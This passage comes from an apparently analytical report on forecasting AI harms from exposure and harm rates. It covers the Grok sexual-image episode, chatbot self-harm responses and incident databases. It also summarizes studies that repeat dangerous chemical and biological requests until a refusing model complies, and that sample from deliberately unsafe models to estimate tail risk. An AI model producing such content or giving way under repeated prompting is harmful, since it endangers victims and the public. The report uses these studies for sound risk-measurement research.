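| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 3 million | 11,400 |

The Center's total includes about 23,000 images of children, extrapolated from 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images.

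Exposure rose 14-fold in nine days if measured in images, but far less if measured in users of X, in which case most of the increase was in harm per user. A forecaster who extended the trends of mid-December would have missed the episode with either unit, because it began with a product change and a celebrity's post. The total number of sexualized images then depended on how quickly the company reacted. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's X account for pictures of real people in bikinis. By The New York Times' estimate, each day of delay added about 200,000 sexualized images.

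An incident count barely reflects the scale of this episode. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Both describe about 3 million images, but together they add only two to the count.

Harms that come in batches, as deaths in air crashes do, vary more than a Poisson interval allows, because chance affects the number of batches. The table shows three ways to get an average of 400 harms a year.

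| Failures per year, on average | Harms per failure | Range covering about 95% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 360 to 440 |
| 20 | 20 | 240 to 580 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 to 800 |

More use normally makes an incident count easier to predict in percentage terms, since chance averages out over larger numbers. But the count gets no easier to predict if developers release the same number of faulty updates and each one reaches ten times as many people.

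Statisticians often handle clustered counts with the negative binomial distribution, as Elvik does for road accidents. It lets the variance exceed the average:

**variance = average + α × average²**

With an average of 362 incidents and an α of 0.04 (an invented value), chance typically moves the count by 21%, compared with 5% under a Poisson model. But forecasters have to estimate α from past years and will set it too low if none of those years included a failure as large as Grok's.

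### Attackers who adapt

Ordinary use is a poor measure of exposure to deliberate attacks, because ChatGPT could gain a hundred million students without gaining any scammers. The number of attempted attacks would be a better measure, but attackers adjust how often they try based on what works.

Suppose a scam call costs 5 cents and one call in 10,000 brings in $1,000, or 10 cents per call on average. If bank warnings cut the success rate by 60%, a call brings in 4 cents and the scammers give up. If cloned voices then cut the cost of a call to 1 cent, the scammers start again, perhaps with many more calls than before. Attempts and success rates depend on each other, so projecting each from its own past trend would give poor forecasts.

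Failed attempts also rarely appear in the data. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees, using breach reports collected by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year after, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose by 40%. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Successful breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at these companies in the earlier year and 96% in the later one. Attackers surely fail more often than that, and the companies probably deal with failed attacks internally without reporting them. Mengesha and colleagues left cyberattacks unclassified because they had no usable trend in either harm or attempts.

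It is unclear whether harm from investment scams that use deepfakes grows in proportion to use. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to any authority or consumer body. The only exposure figures found were security companies' growth rates, which ranged from a fourfold rise in detected deepfakes to a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts on call centres. Attempts may be growing faster than losses, but the data are too poor to confirm it. Voice-clone fraud can be classified, but only by counting everyone whom scammers might target, which is a weak measure of exposure.

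Usage figures from AI companies can't fill this gap, partly because nobody knows which tools the scammers used. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Developers know something about attempts on their own systems. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had identified over a year, who typically sought help with about 15 attack techniques each. But the count of malicious users would rise if Anthropic got better at catching them, even if their actual number stayed the same.

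### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a developer tests a model on a million prompts and sees no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million, so ten billion real prompts could produce anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, narrow this range by using information from near misses. A model that refuses a request may comply if someone repeats it a thousand times. They measure this probability, *p*, for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

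**score = −log(−log p)**

They then take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set. In the following invented example, the developer has measured the values in the top two rows and extrapolates the rest. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −log *p*.

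| Worst prompt in | −log p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

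The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The researchers drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new applications, and their largest deployments were far smaller than real ones.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts can fail because a small test set may contain none of the rarest and most dangerous kind of prompt, and scores on common prompts are little help in predicting it. The tail of the scores may also curve upwards instead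 of following a line. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably, and a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error on the real prompts by a factor of 3.2.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweight the answers to get the original model's probabilities. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Harm per conversation could therefore change if people start phrasing their requests differently, even if the model and the topics stay the same.

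A forecaster cannot always treat a tail probability as a harm rate and multiply it by use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 test prompts. But they generate those prompts artificially, and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

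### Severity and catastrophe

Counting incidents treats a false legal citation and a mass poisoning as equals. Forecasters can correct for this with another factor:

**total harm = exposure × harm rate × average severity**

The average harm per incident can change as the number of incidents changes. In the FBI's figures, complaints of investment fraud rose about 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but losses rose only 1.3-fold, from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The average reported loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,000.

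Harm rates calculated from past incidents can miss rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI-caused accident that kills a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, possibly more than all other AI harms combined, yet a ten-year record has a 99% chance of containing no such accident. A harm rate calculated from such a record would leave out these deaths, however much use it was multiplied by. Greater use may not be the main cause of a catastrophe anyway, since one could require an ability that earlier models lacked. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident data are little help in anticipating harms that have never occurred.

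Defenders of the split forecast can reply that these are mostly objections to using one rate for everything. Finer categories allow a different unit and elasticity for each kind of harm, such as miles for robotaxis and estimated attempts for fraud. But small categories have noisier counts.

Severity weights would stop minor incidents from dominating the total. Booth describes a tool by Simon Mylius of MIT and colleagues that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type and severity of harm, though nobody has fully validated it. The database's reports are often vague about scale. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 database entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025, and their software's estimate ranged from 23 to 970,166 victims.

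Forecasters can treat large shared failures as separate scenarios. Suppose they expect 500 routine harms next year, plus a 20% chance of a faulty update that causes 5,000 more. The average is 1,500, but the actual total will probably be near either 500 or 5,500. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful than reporting the average.

An unprecedented catastrophe also needs its own scenario. A forecaster might multiply the number of people with access to a dangerous capability by the chance that any one of them tries to use it and the chance that an attempt succeeds. This still multiplies exposure by a harm rate, but it relies on expert judgement and tests of what models can do, because there is no past rate to extend. Forecasters should keep it separate from the total for routine incidents, so that readers don't mistake a fall in those incidents for evidence that a catastrophe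 has become less likely.

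## Which incident databases could support a split forecast?

Only driverless cars have public records that let a forecaster count harms and divide them by a measured amount of use. The two large databases that cover every kind of AI depend on news stories, so their totals vary with journalists' attention and editors' time. New reporting laws in Europe and three American states will add little public data.

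### What a forecaster needs from a source

Six properties matter most:

- **A stable definition.** An event that counted in 2023 should still count in 2026.
- **Known coverage.** The forecaster needs to know what share of harms the source catches, or at least that the share isn't changing.
- **Event dates.** A source that gives only the date of a news article puts some harms in the wrong year.
- **Severity.** Each entry should show how serious the harm was.
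- **System identity.** Each entry should name the system, so that the forecaster can match it to that system's use.
- **A matching exposure series.** Somebody has to publish how much people used the same systems in the same places and years.

The table compares the main sources against this list. MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the entries in the AI Incident Database but no entries of its own.

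| Source | Stable definition | Known coverage | Event dates | Severity | System named | Exposure series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, but includes near harms | No | Yes, some approximate | Only in the text | Often not | No |
| OECD monitor | Method changed in 2024 | No | Mostly dates of news | Yes, by language model | Sometimes | No |
| MIT tracker | Same as AI Incident Database | No | Same | Yes, with errors | Same | No |
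| US federal crash reports | Rules changed in 2025 | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company publishes mileage |
| California driverless-car reports | Yes | Good | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, yearly mileage |
| US medical device reports | Yes | Poor | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the AI's role | No |
| New AI reporting laws | Too new to judge | A few developers | Not public | Not public | Not public | No |

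### News-based databases

Volunteers send articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents there in the spring of 2026. The database had received 5,866 submissions by then, 84% from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use translation software to cover the foreign press. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped, the database would record fewer new incidents even if just as many occurred.

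The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page now lists Incident 1783, though the numbering runs slightly ahead of the number of incidents. The editors are also adding entries faster. Atherton reported 46 new entries for August and September 2024, or 23 a month. The pace was 36 a month in the winter of 2025–26, according to Atherton, and 49 a month from May to July 2026.

Many new entries describe events from earlier years. Of the first 122 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 37 are dated 2025 and ten are dated 2020 to 2024. The 2025 count gained at least 37 incidents in those three months, about a tenth of the 362 that Stanford HAI first reported. The dates are reliable enough for yearly totals but doubtful for monthly ones. Fourteen of the 122 entries are dated the first of a month, compared with about four expected by chance, so the editors probably often know only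 the month.

The OECD explains that its automatic monitor, *AIM*, uses a news service to group articles about the same event and language models to label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. In the spring of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, or 14,530 in all. By 1 December, *AIM* listed about 19,533.

This total can also go down. In mid-September the OECD showed about 17,629 entries, the newest dated 14 September. Another OECD listing, with entries up to 16 September, showed about 17,048. One possible cause is that the OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries since November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. Until it finishes, a trend that spans the switch may partly reflect the change of method.

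The software collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. Reporters often return to a story when there is an arrest or a lawsuit, so one harm may get several entries. One entry dated 1 December 2026 concerns New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images that Grok generated, a harm that at least two earlier entries covered. Two other entries from that day appear to describe a single breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them combines it with a British hacking test. Of the 17 entries dated 1 December, six are hazards, including a warning about falling gold prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

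Duplicates and general stories can greatly distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbot-related self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed such entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A forecaster can check one kind of harm by hand this way, but not 19,533 entries, and the site limits downloads to 100 results at a time.

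MIT's tracker uses a language model to label entries in the AI Incident Database and rate their severity in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. Mylius (2025) reports in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that spot checks suggested about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off.

These errors distort counts of rare, severe harms the most. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe, and that the model labels them all correctly but also labels 2% of the others as severe. That adds about 20 false cases, so only about half of the incidents labeled severe actually are. The tool also uses the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so unless the same version rates every year's incidents, a change of model could look like a change in harm.

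The tracker is still useful for splitting the total into categories with different trends, which a single growth rate for the whole database would hide. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of recorded incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

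### How a harm drops out before anyone counts it

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Take a voice-clone scam:

1. **Detection.** The victim has to discover that the caller was not her daughter.
2. **Attribution.** She or the police have to suspect a cloned voice and not a human impersonator.
3. **Recording.** Somebody has to write the case down and keep the record.
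4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach somebody who reports it, such as a journalist.
5. **Capture.** A volunteer or a piece of software has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope.** The case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

If 70% of harms passed each of the six stages, only 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶). The count rises or falls in proportion to the share that passes any one stage. If victims became quicker to suspect AI and 84% of harms passed the attribution stage instead of 70%, the count would rise by a fifth even if the number of scams stayed the same.

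Harm is more likely to pass through these stages if it is sudden and dramatic and affects English speakers who complain publicly. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. In the second case, no individual can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

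A constant bias wouldn't spoil a forecast of growth, but the bias is likely to change at several stages. Translation tools help volunteers find foreign stories, lawsuits reveal old cases, and people now suspect AI where they once wouldn't have.

### How well news reports track real crashes

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to check what the AI Incident Database shows about driverless cars. One co-author, Sean McGregor, heads the organisation behind the database, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against it.

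They sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" and two "endemic" phases to "rare and mitigated". A month's phase depends on how its count compares with the series' average and whether the count is rising.

Over 85 months, the two sources gave the same phase in 13, or 15.3%. If each source had kept its mix of labels but assigned them to months at random, they would have agreed 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

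**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

The period they describe, January 2019 to February 2025, is actually 74 months long, so the exact figures may be slightly off.

The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no driverless-car incidents in those months while California had collisions in every month. In the other 39 months the phases agreed a third of the time, which would give a kappa of roughly 0.15, still poor agreement. The sources also count different things, since the database includes Tesla crashes and crashes in other states but leaves out minor collisions that nobody wrote about. Monthly phases are a hard test for a database with at most four driverless-car incidents a month.

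But the raw counts matched no better, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.20, which was not statistically significant. A search for sudden changes found five in California's data and three in the database, but only two coincided. For driverless cars, the news-based count is a bad substitute for the crash count. Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California mileage and found a falling rate, but chance could easily have produced the fall (p = 0.27).

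They argue that experts can learn more by reading the reports than by running statistics on the counts. Using only the reports, they identified Waymo's first recorded collision in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023 as the points when California's exposure to driverless cars changed. They ignored the state's data for this exercise, but they knew the industry's history well, so the result is weak evidence that a panel could do the same for a less familiar technology.

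The deepfake analysis had no official record for comparison. Its stand-in for exposure was the number of GitHub stars, which programmers give to software they like, for eight open-source tools, with each star losing half its weight every two years. A regression then removed the influence of these stars and of Google searches for "deepfake" from the monthly counts of 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025.

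The remainder jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, then stayed nearly flat for 43 months at 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run average. Recorded incidents must therefore have grown roughly in line with the tools' popularity and public interest over that period. Abraham and colleagues call this phase "endemic and unmitigated". Under their own six-phase rules it would have been "mitigated", but they chose the more cautious term because they saw no proof that any intervention had structurally reduced the risk.

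The jump remained after changes to the stars' half-life and several other settings. But every version measured exposure with GitHub stars, which leave out commercial apps and features like Grok's picture editor. Abraham and colleagues accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk per use.

### Reports that the law requires

US federal rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes nationwide, but not how far their cars drove. California collects both, and Abraham and colleagues say this combination is unavailable anywhere else in AI.

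Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports. The agency warns against using them to calculate rates, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use each device. It can also be hard to tell whether a device's AI caused the event. News databases don't supply the missing information quickly. One entry Atherton lists for the summer of 2026 concerns a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023.

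Laws aimed at AI in general will produce few public statistics. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, and those with the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish these reports, and its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

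California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, sets out these deadlines and describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, as similar. Mengesha and colleagues note that the California and New York laws apply to only a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the state to publish individual reports, though California must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

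Even a published count of reports under the New York law would need careful interpretation. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and more companies will cross that threshold as the industry grows, so reports could rise without any change in safety.

Other countries with rules include South Korea and China, where companies have had to report illegal AI-generated content since 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim. None of these AI laws provides a public series on how much people use the systems, so even complete incident reports would leave a split forecast without the exposure data it needs.

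Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They found that a system designed to help an industry learn tends to need different rules from one designed to hold companies to account, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary system and guarantee anonymity.

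A voluntary reporting system can collect many near misses, but its yearly count depends on how much people trust it. Forecasters would do better with compulsory reports and a fixed threshold, such as any injury that needs hospital treatment. Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many groups, as happens with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison centres all contribute. This approach catches more harms, but somebody has to merge duplicate reports, and each new group raises the count.

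McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but have a reason to resist keeping such records because they create legal liability. McGregor suggests that governments, which use a lot of AI themselves, have their own interest in recording failures.

### Correcting for changes in coverage

The simplest remedy is to count only incidents that the database would have caught in every year. A forecaster could fix a list of countries and national newspapers, for example, or count only deaths and criminal charges, which reporters are less likely to miss. This would exclude incidents found only through special searches, such as Atherton's in Kosovo. The count would also be smaller, so random variation would be larger relative to the total.

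Allowing for late reports is also fairly easy. Insurers and epidemiologists estimate how much of a year's total usually arrives by a given date and scale up:

**final count ≈ count so far ÷ share usually recorded by this age**

Stanford HAI's first total for 2023 included about 83% of the incidents known a year later. Dividing 2025's first count of 362 by 0.83 gives about 440, which implies nearly 80 late entries. But one summer's batch already added 37, almost half of that, so the correction may be too small. The 83% share also depends on how hard the editors search old news, which varies from year to year.

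Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting delays for driverless-car incidents. By their figures, half of the delays are shorter than about 17 days, but one in eight is longer than a year. But they measured delays from the dates of news reports, and an article may go unnoticed for years before somebody submits it to the database. A correction for the database has to use the date editors created each entry. Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting, and McGregor says it is possible for AI incidents "but also super hard".

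**Using the overlap between databases.** If two databases search independently, the number of incidents that they share gives an estimate of how many both have missed:

**total harms ≈ (count in A × count in B) ÷ count in both**

Suppose database A has 120 incidents of some kind, B has 80, and 40 appear in both. A contains half of B's incidents, so it probably contains about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 240. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

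The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on the news, so a widely reported harm is likely to appear in both. Estimating total harm from their overlap therefore gives too low a number, and it misses harms that never reach the press. The method may work better for trends. Suppose one database's count rises from 100 to 180, while the share of the other's incidents that it also contains rises from 50% to 75%. The estimated total then goes from 200 to 240, so harm would have grown by 20% rather than 80%. Estimating a trend this way takes far more cases than are available for chatbot-related self-harm in 2025, for which Mengesha and colleagues found six in one database and three in the other.

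**Adjusting for media attention.** A talk by the OECD's team, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. Dividing by AI news removes growth that comes only from more coverage. But journalists also write more about AI because people use it more, so dividing also removes some real growth. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each of 14 themes as a share of coverage. These shares add up to 100%, so a wave of deepfake stories can make privacy incidents appear to decline even if their number hasn't changed.

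Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report. A survey that asks a random sample the same question every year doesn't depend on what journalists find interesting.

Surveys can also estimate what share of victims complain, which helps forecasters infer the number of victims from the number of complaints. If 5% of investment fraud victims complained to the FBI, the 73,000 complaints in 2025 would imply about 1.5 million victims, while a 4% share would imply 1.8 million. A forecaster who didn't know that the share had dropped from 5% to 4% would undercount victims by a fifth. But surveys work badly for rare harms, since a harm that affects one person in 10,000 would typically turn up once in a sample of 10,000. Fraud victims also often can't tell whether the scammer used AI.

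### Which harms can be forecast from which source now

| Harm | Best current count | Exposure series | What a forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in driverless-car crashes | Federal and California crash reports | Company mileage | A full split forecast, for companies that publish mileage |
| Poor chatbot responses about self-harm | Estimates from OpenAI's tests | Estimated conversations | A rough split forecast with a wide range |
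| Invented citations in court filings | AI Incident Database | None | Extend the recorded count |
| Fraud with deepfakes or cloned voices | FBI complaints that mention AI | None for attempted scams | Extend the count once there are several comparable years |
| Sexual deepfakes | Surveys, where they exist | Images generated, rarely published | Estimate the direction of change |
| Damage by AI agents | Company disclosures and news | Capacity to run agents | Compare scenarios |
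| Biased hiring, misdiagnosis | Lawsuits and device reports | None | Very little |

Court filings are a promising place to get better data because they are public and judges who find an invented citation often say so in writing. A forecaster could search court records directly instead of waiting for news stories. Atherton's summer 2026 batch has 19 entries for false citations and similar failures in formal records, and several describe court sanctions against lawyers. The number of filings lawyers prepare with AI is still missing, but a yearly survey of lawyers could estimate it.

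Agents are a harder case because their use is growing so fast, and neither news database could yet support a separate growth rate for them. Atherton's batch has only 11 entries for agents and AI-assisted hacking combined, and the editors held several agent incidents from late July for the next batch.

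## How is such a forecast built and tested?

The few published forecasts of AI incidents extrapolate from past incident counts or rely on expert judgement, without separating the amount of use from the harm per use. Forecasting the two separately takes more steps, and the estimates of chatbot-related self-harm contain just enough data to try them.

### An incident forecast up to 2030

In November 2025, a hackathon team forecast that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They forecast recorded incidents, not harms, and used no data on how much people use AI.

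The team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly counts, giving recent years more weight. In this model, the expected count grows by a roughly constant factor each year, but that factor can change in 2021, when incidents began to rise faster. A second model divides each year's total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use. The team used random simulations to estimate a range. The central forecast grows by about 45% a year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

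The multiple of 6 to 11 comes from dividing that interval by 215, the team's count for 2024. Measured from their forecast for 2025, the rise is only 4- to 8-fold. They assumed that incidents would keep rising, so their model can't forecast a turning point. They acknowledge that growth would probably level off once AI was fully adopted.

The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier years only. It missed by 16 incidents on average, compared with 26 for a simple baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, and it was a weak one. It multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth, which gives a forecast 30% too low for a series that grows by exactly 50% a year. Repeating 2023's growth would have given 227 incidents for 2024, about as close to the team's count of 215 as the model's forecast of 204.

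The team forecast 302 incidents for 2025, and Stanford HAI later published a count of 362. The forecast was therefore 17% too low, even though the team made it when most of the year was over. The two totals may not be fully comparable, since Stanford HAI's count for 2024 was 233 and the team's was 215. Repeating the growth in the team's own counts gives 310 for 2025, so the more elaborate model again did no better than a simple calculation.

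It is too early to score the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November, about 500 more than at the start of the year, but many of the new entries describe older events. If about 60% are dated 2026, as in Atherton's summer batch, the database had about 300 incidents from 2026 by then. Late entries will raise that number.

### Crowds and expert panels

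Other forecasters have used judgement instead of a model. In February 2026 the drug company Roche asked on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026 (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The count for the same months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Repeating that growth would give 180, but the crowd evidently expected growth to slow sharply. Its early forecast put a 72.5% chance on a count from 105 to 134 and only 2% on 165 or more.

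Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Another question concerned cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025:

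| Median expert forecast of losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Another six years at that pace would take them to about $87 billion in 2031, more than the experts expected even with rapid AI progress. The survey uses separate scenarios for how capable AI becomes, which helps show what the forecast depends on. But we can't tell from the survey whether the experts expected more attacks or more damaging ones.

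### Defining the harm

A split forecast needs a harm and an exposure that match. Mengesha and colleagues define both with their question template, which they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They adapted it from a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Their self-harm question breaks down as follows:

| Part | Self-harm example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between American users and chatbots |
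| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year |

The subject and opportunity together define exposure, which here is a number of conversations. The risk event defines the harm. Someone interested in teenagers could make them the subject, but would then need data on teenagers for both exposure and the harm rate.

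A question can also be too narrow to answer. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is suicide, a search of an incident database finds few full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should widen the question.

A forecaster also has to decide in advance how the outcome will be determined. Good Judgment Open's question specifies the OECD web page, the filter to apply and roughly when to take the total. Nobody publishes a count of poor chatbot responses, so the only way to check a self-harm forecast is to repeat the original estimate with the same method. If OpenAI stopped publishing its models' rate of poor responses, nobody could score the forecast.

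### Putting a range on each estimate

The next step is to estimate past exposure and harm and say how uncertain each estimate is. Mengesha and colleagues do this with an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. They turn this into a distribution with

**true value = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) ÷ 1.96**

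Here *Z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The distribution of the true value is symmetrical on a log scale, so the value is as likely to be at least double the estimate as to be at most half of it, and it cannot be negative.

The analyst then draws a value for each quantity, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times, discarding any result below the number of harms already recorded in an incident database. This makes no difference for self-harm, because the database entries for 2025 imply at least about 10,000 poor responses and the estimate is 4 million.

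The forecaster chooses *u* by judgement. Mengesha and colleagues show how to carry uncertainty through the calculation, but they give no formula for how large it should be.

Forecasters should also use the raw draws instead of the published label weights, which include an adjustment that makes sense for a cautious label but would distort a forecast. Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 59% after moving weight to "unclassifiable" to reflect doubt about the direction of each trend. In a recalculation from their inputs, harm per use falls and exposure rises in about 82% of the draws.

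### A worked forecast for 2026

Mengesha and colleagues estimate 4 million relevant American conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Poor responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

Direct extrapolation repeats the growth in poor responses:

**4 million × (4 ÷ 2.4) = 6.7 million**

For the split forecast, suppose the number of conversations grows 1.5-fold to 18 million, matching the growth in ChatGPT's weekly users in the year to September 2026. The forecast then depends on the share of those conversations that goes badly.

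| Forecast for 2026 | Conversations | Share with a poor response | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extrapolation | | | 6.7 million |
| No change from 2025 | | | 4.0 million |
| Split, share falls as it did in 2025 | 18 million | 18.5% | 3.3 million |
| Split, share stays at 2025 average | 18 million | 33% | 6.0 million |
| Split, share stays at late-2025 level | 18 million | 8% | 1.4 million |

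If the share keeps falling at the same pace, the split forecast is half the direct one. The whole difference comes from exposure, because conversations tripled in 2025 but grow only 1.5-fold in the new forecast. If the share stays flat, the split forecast is close to the direct one, but only by coincidence. Direct extrapolation continues both the fast growth in use and the fall in the share. The flat case assumes slower growth and no fall, and these two changes roughly cancel out.

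The last row may be the most realistic of the three splits if OpenAI's improvements have lasted and other companies have made similar ones. The 8% comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, so applying it to every chatbot is optimistic.

The growth factor of 1.5 is probably too low because it is applied to the 2025 total, which includes the early months, when fewer people used chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 243 million Americans were using chatbots each week by December 2025. If 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week, that comes to 19 million conversations in 2026 even with no growth in users, or 1.6 times the 2025 total. If the number of users instead grew steadily by half during 2026, the year's total would be about 24 million, twice the 2025 total. The first split would then give 4.4 million poor responses instead of 3.3 million.

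This problem affects any forecast that applies growth in users between two dates to a yearly total. Working month by month avoids it.

**A simulated interval.** To put a range on the 3.3 million, suppose the forecaster chooses these uncertainty factors:

| Input | Central value | Uncertainty factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor responses in 2025 | 4 million | 2 | 2 to 8 million |
| Growth in conversations | × 1.5 | 1.5 | × 1.0 to × 2.25 |
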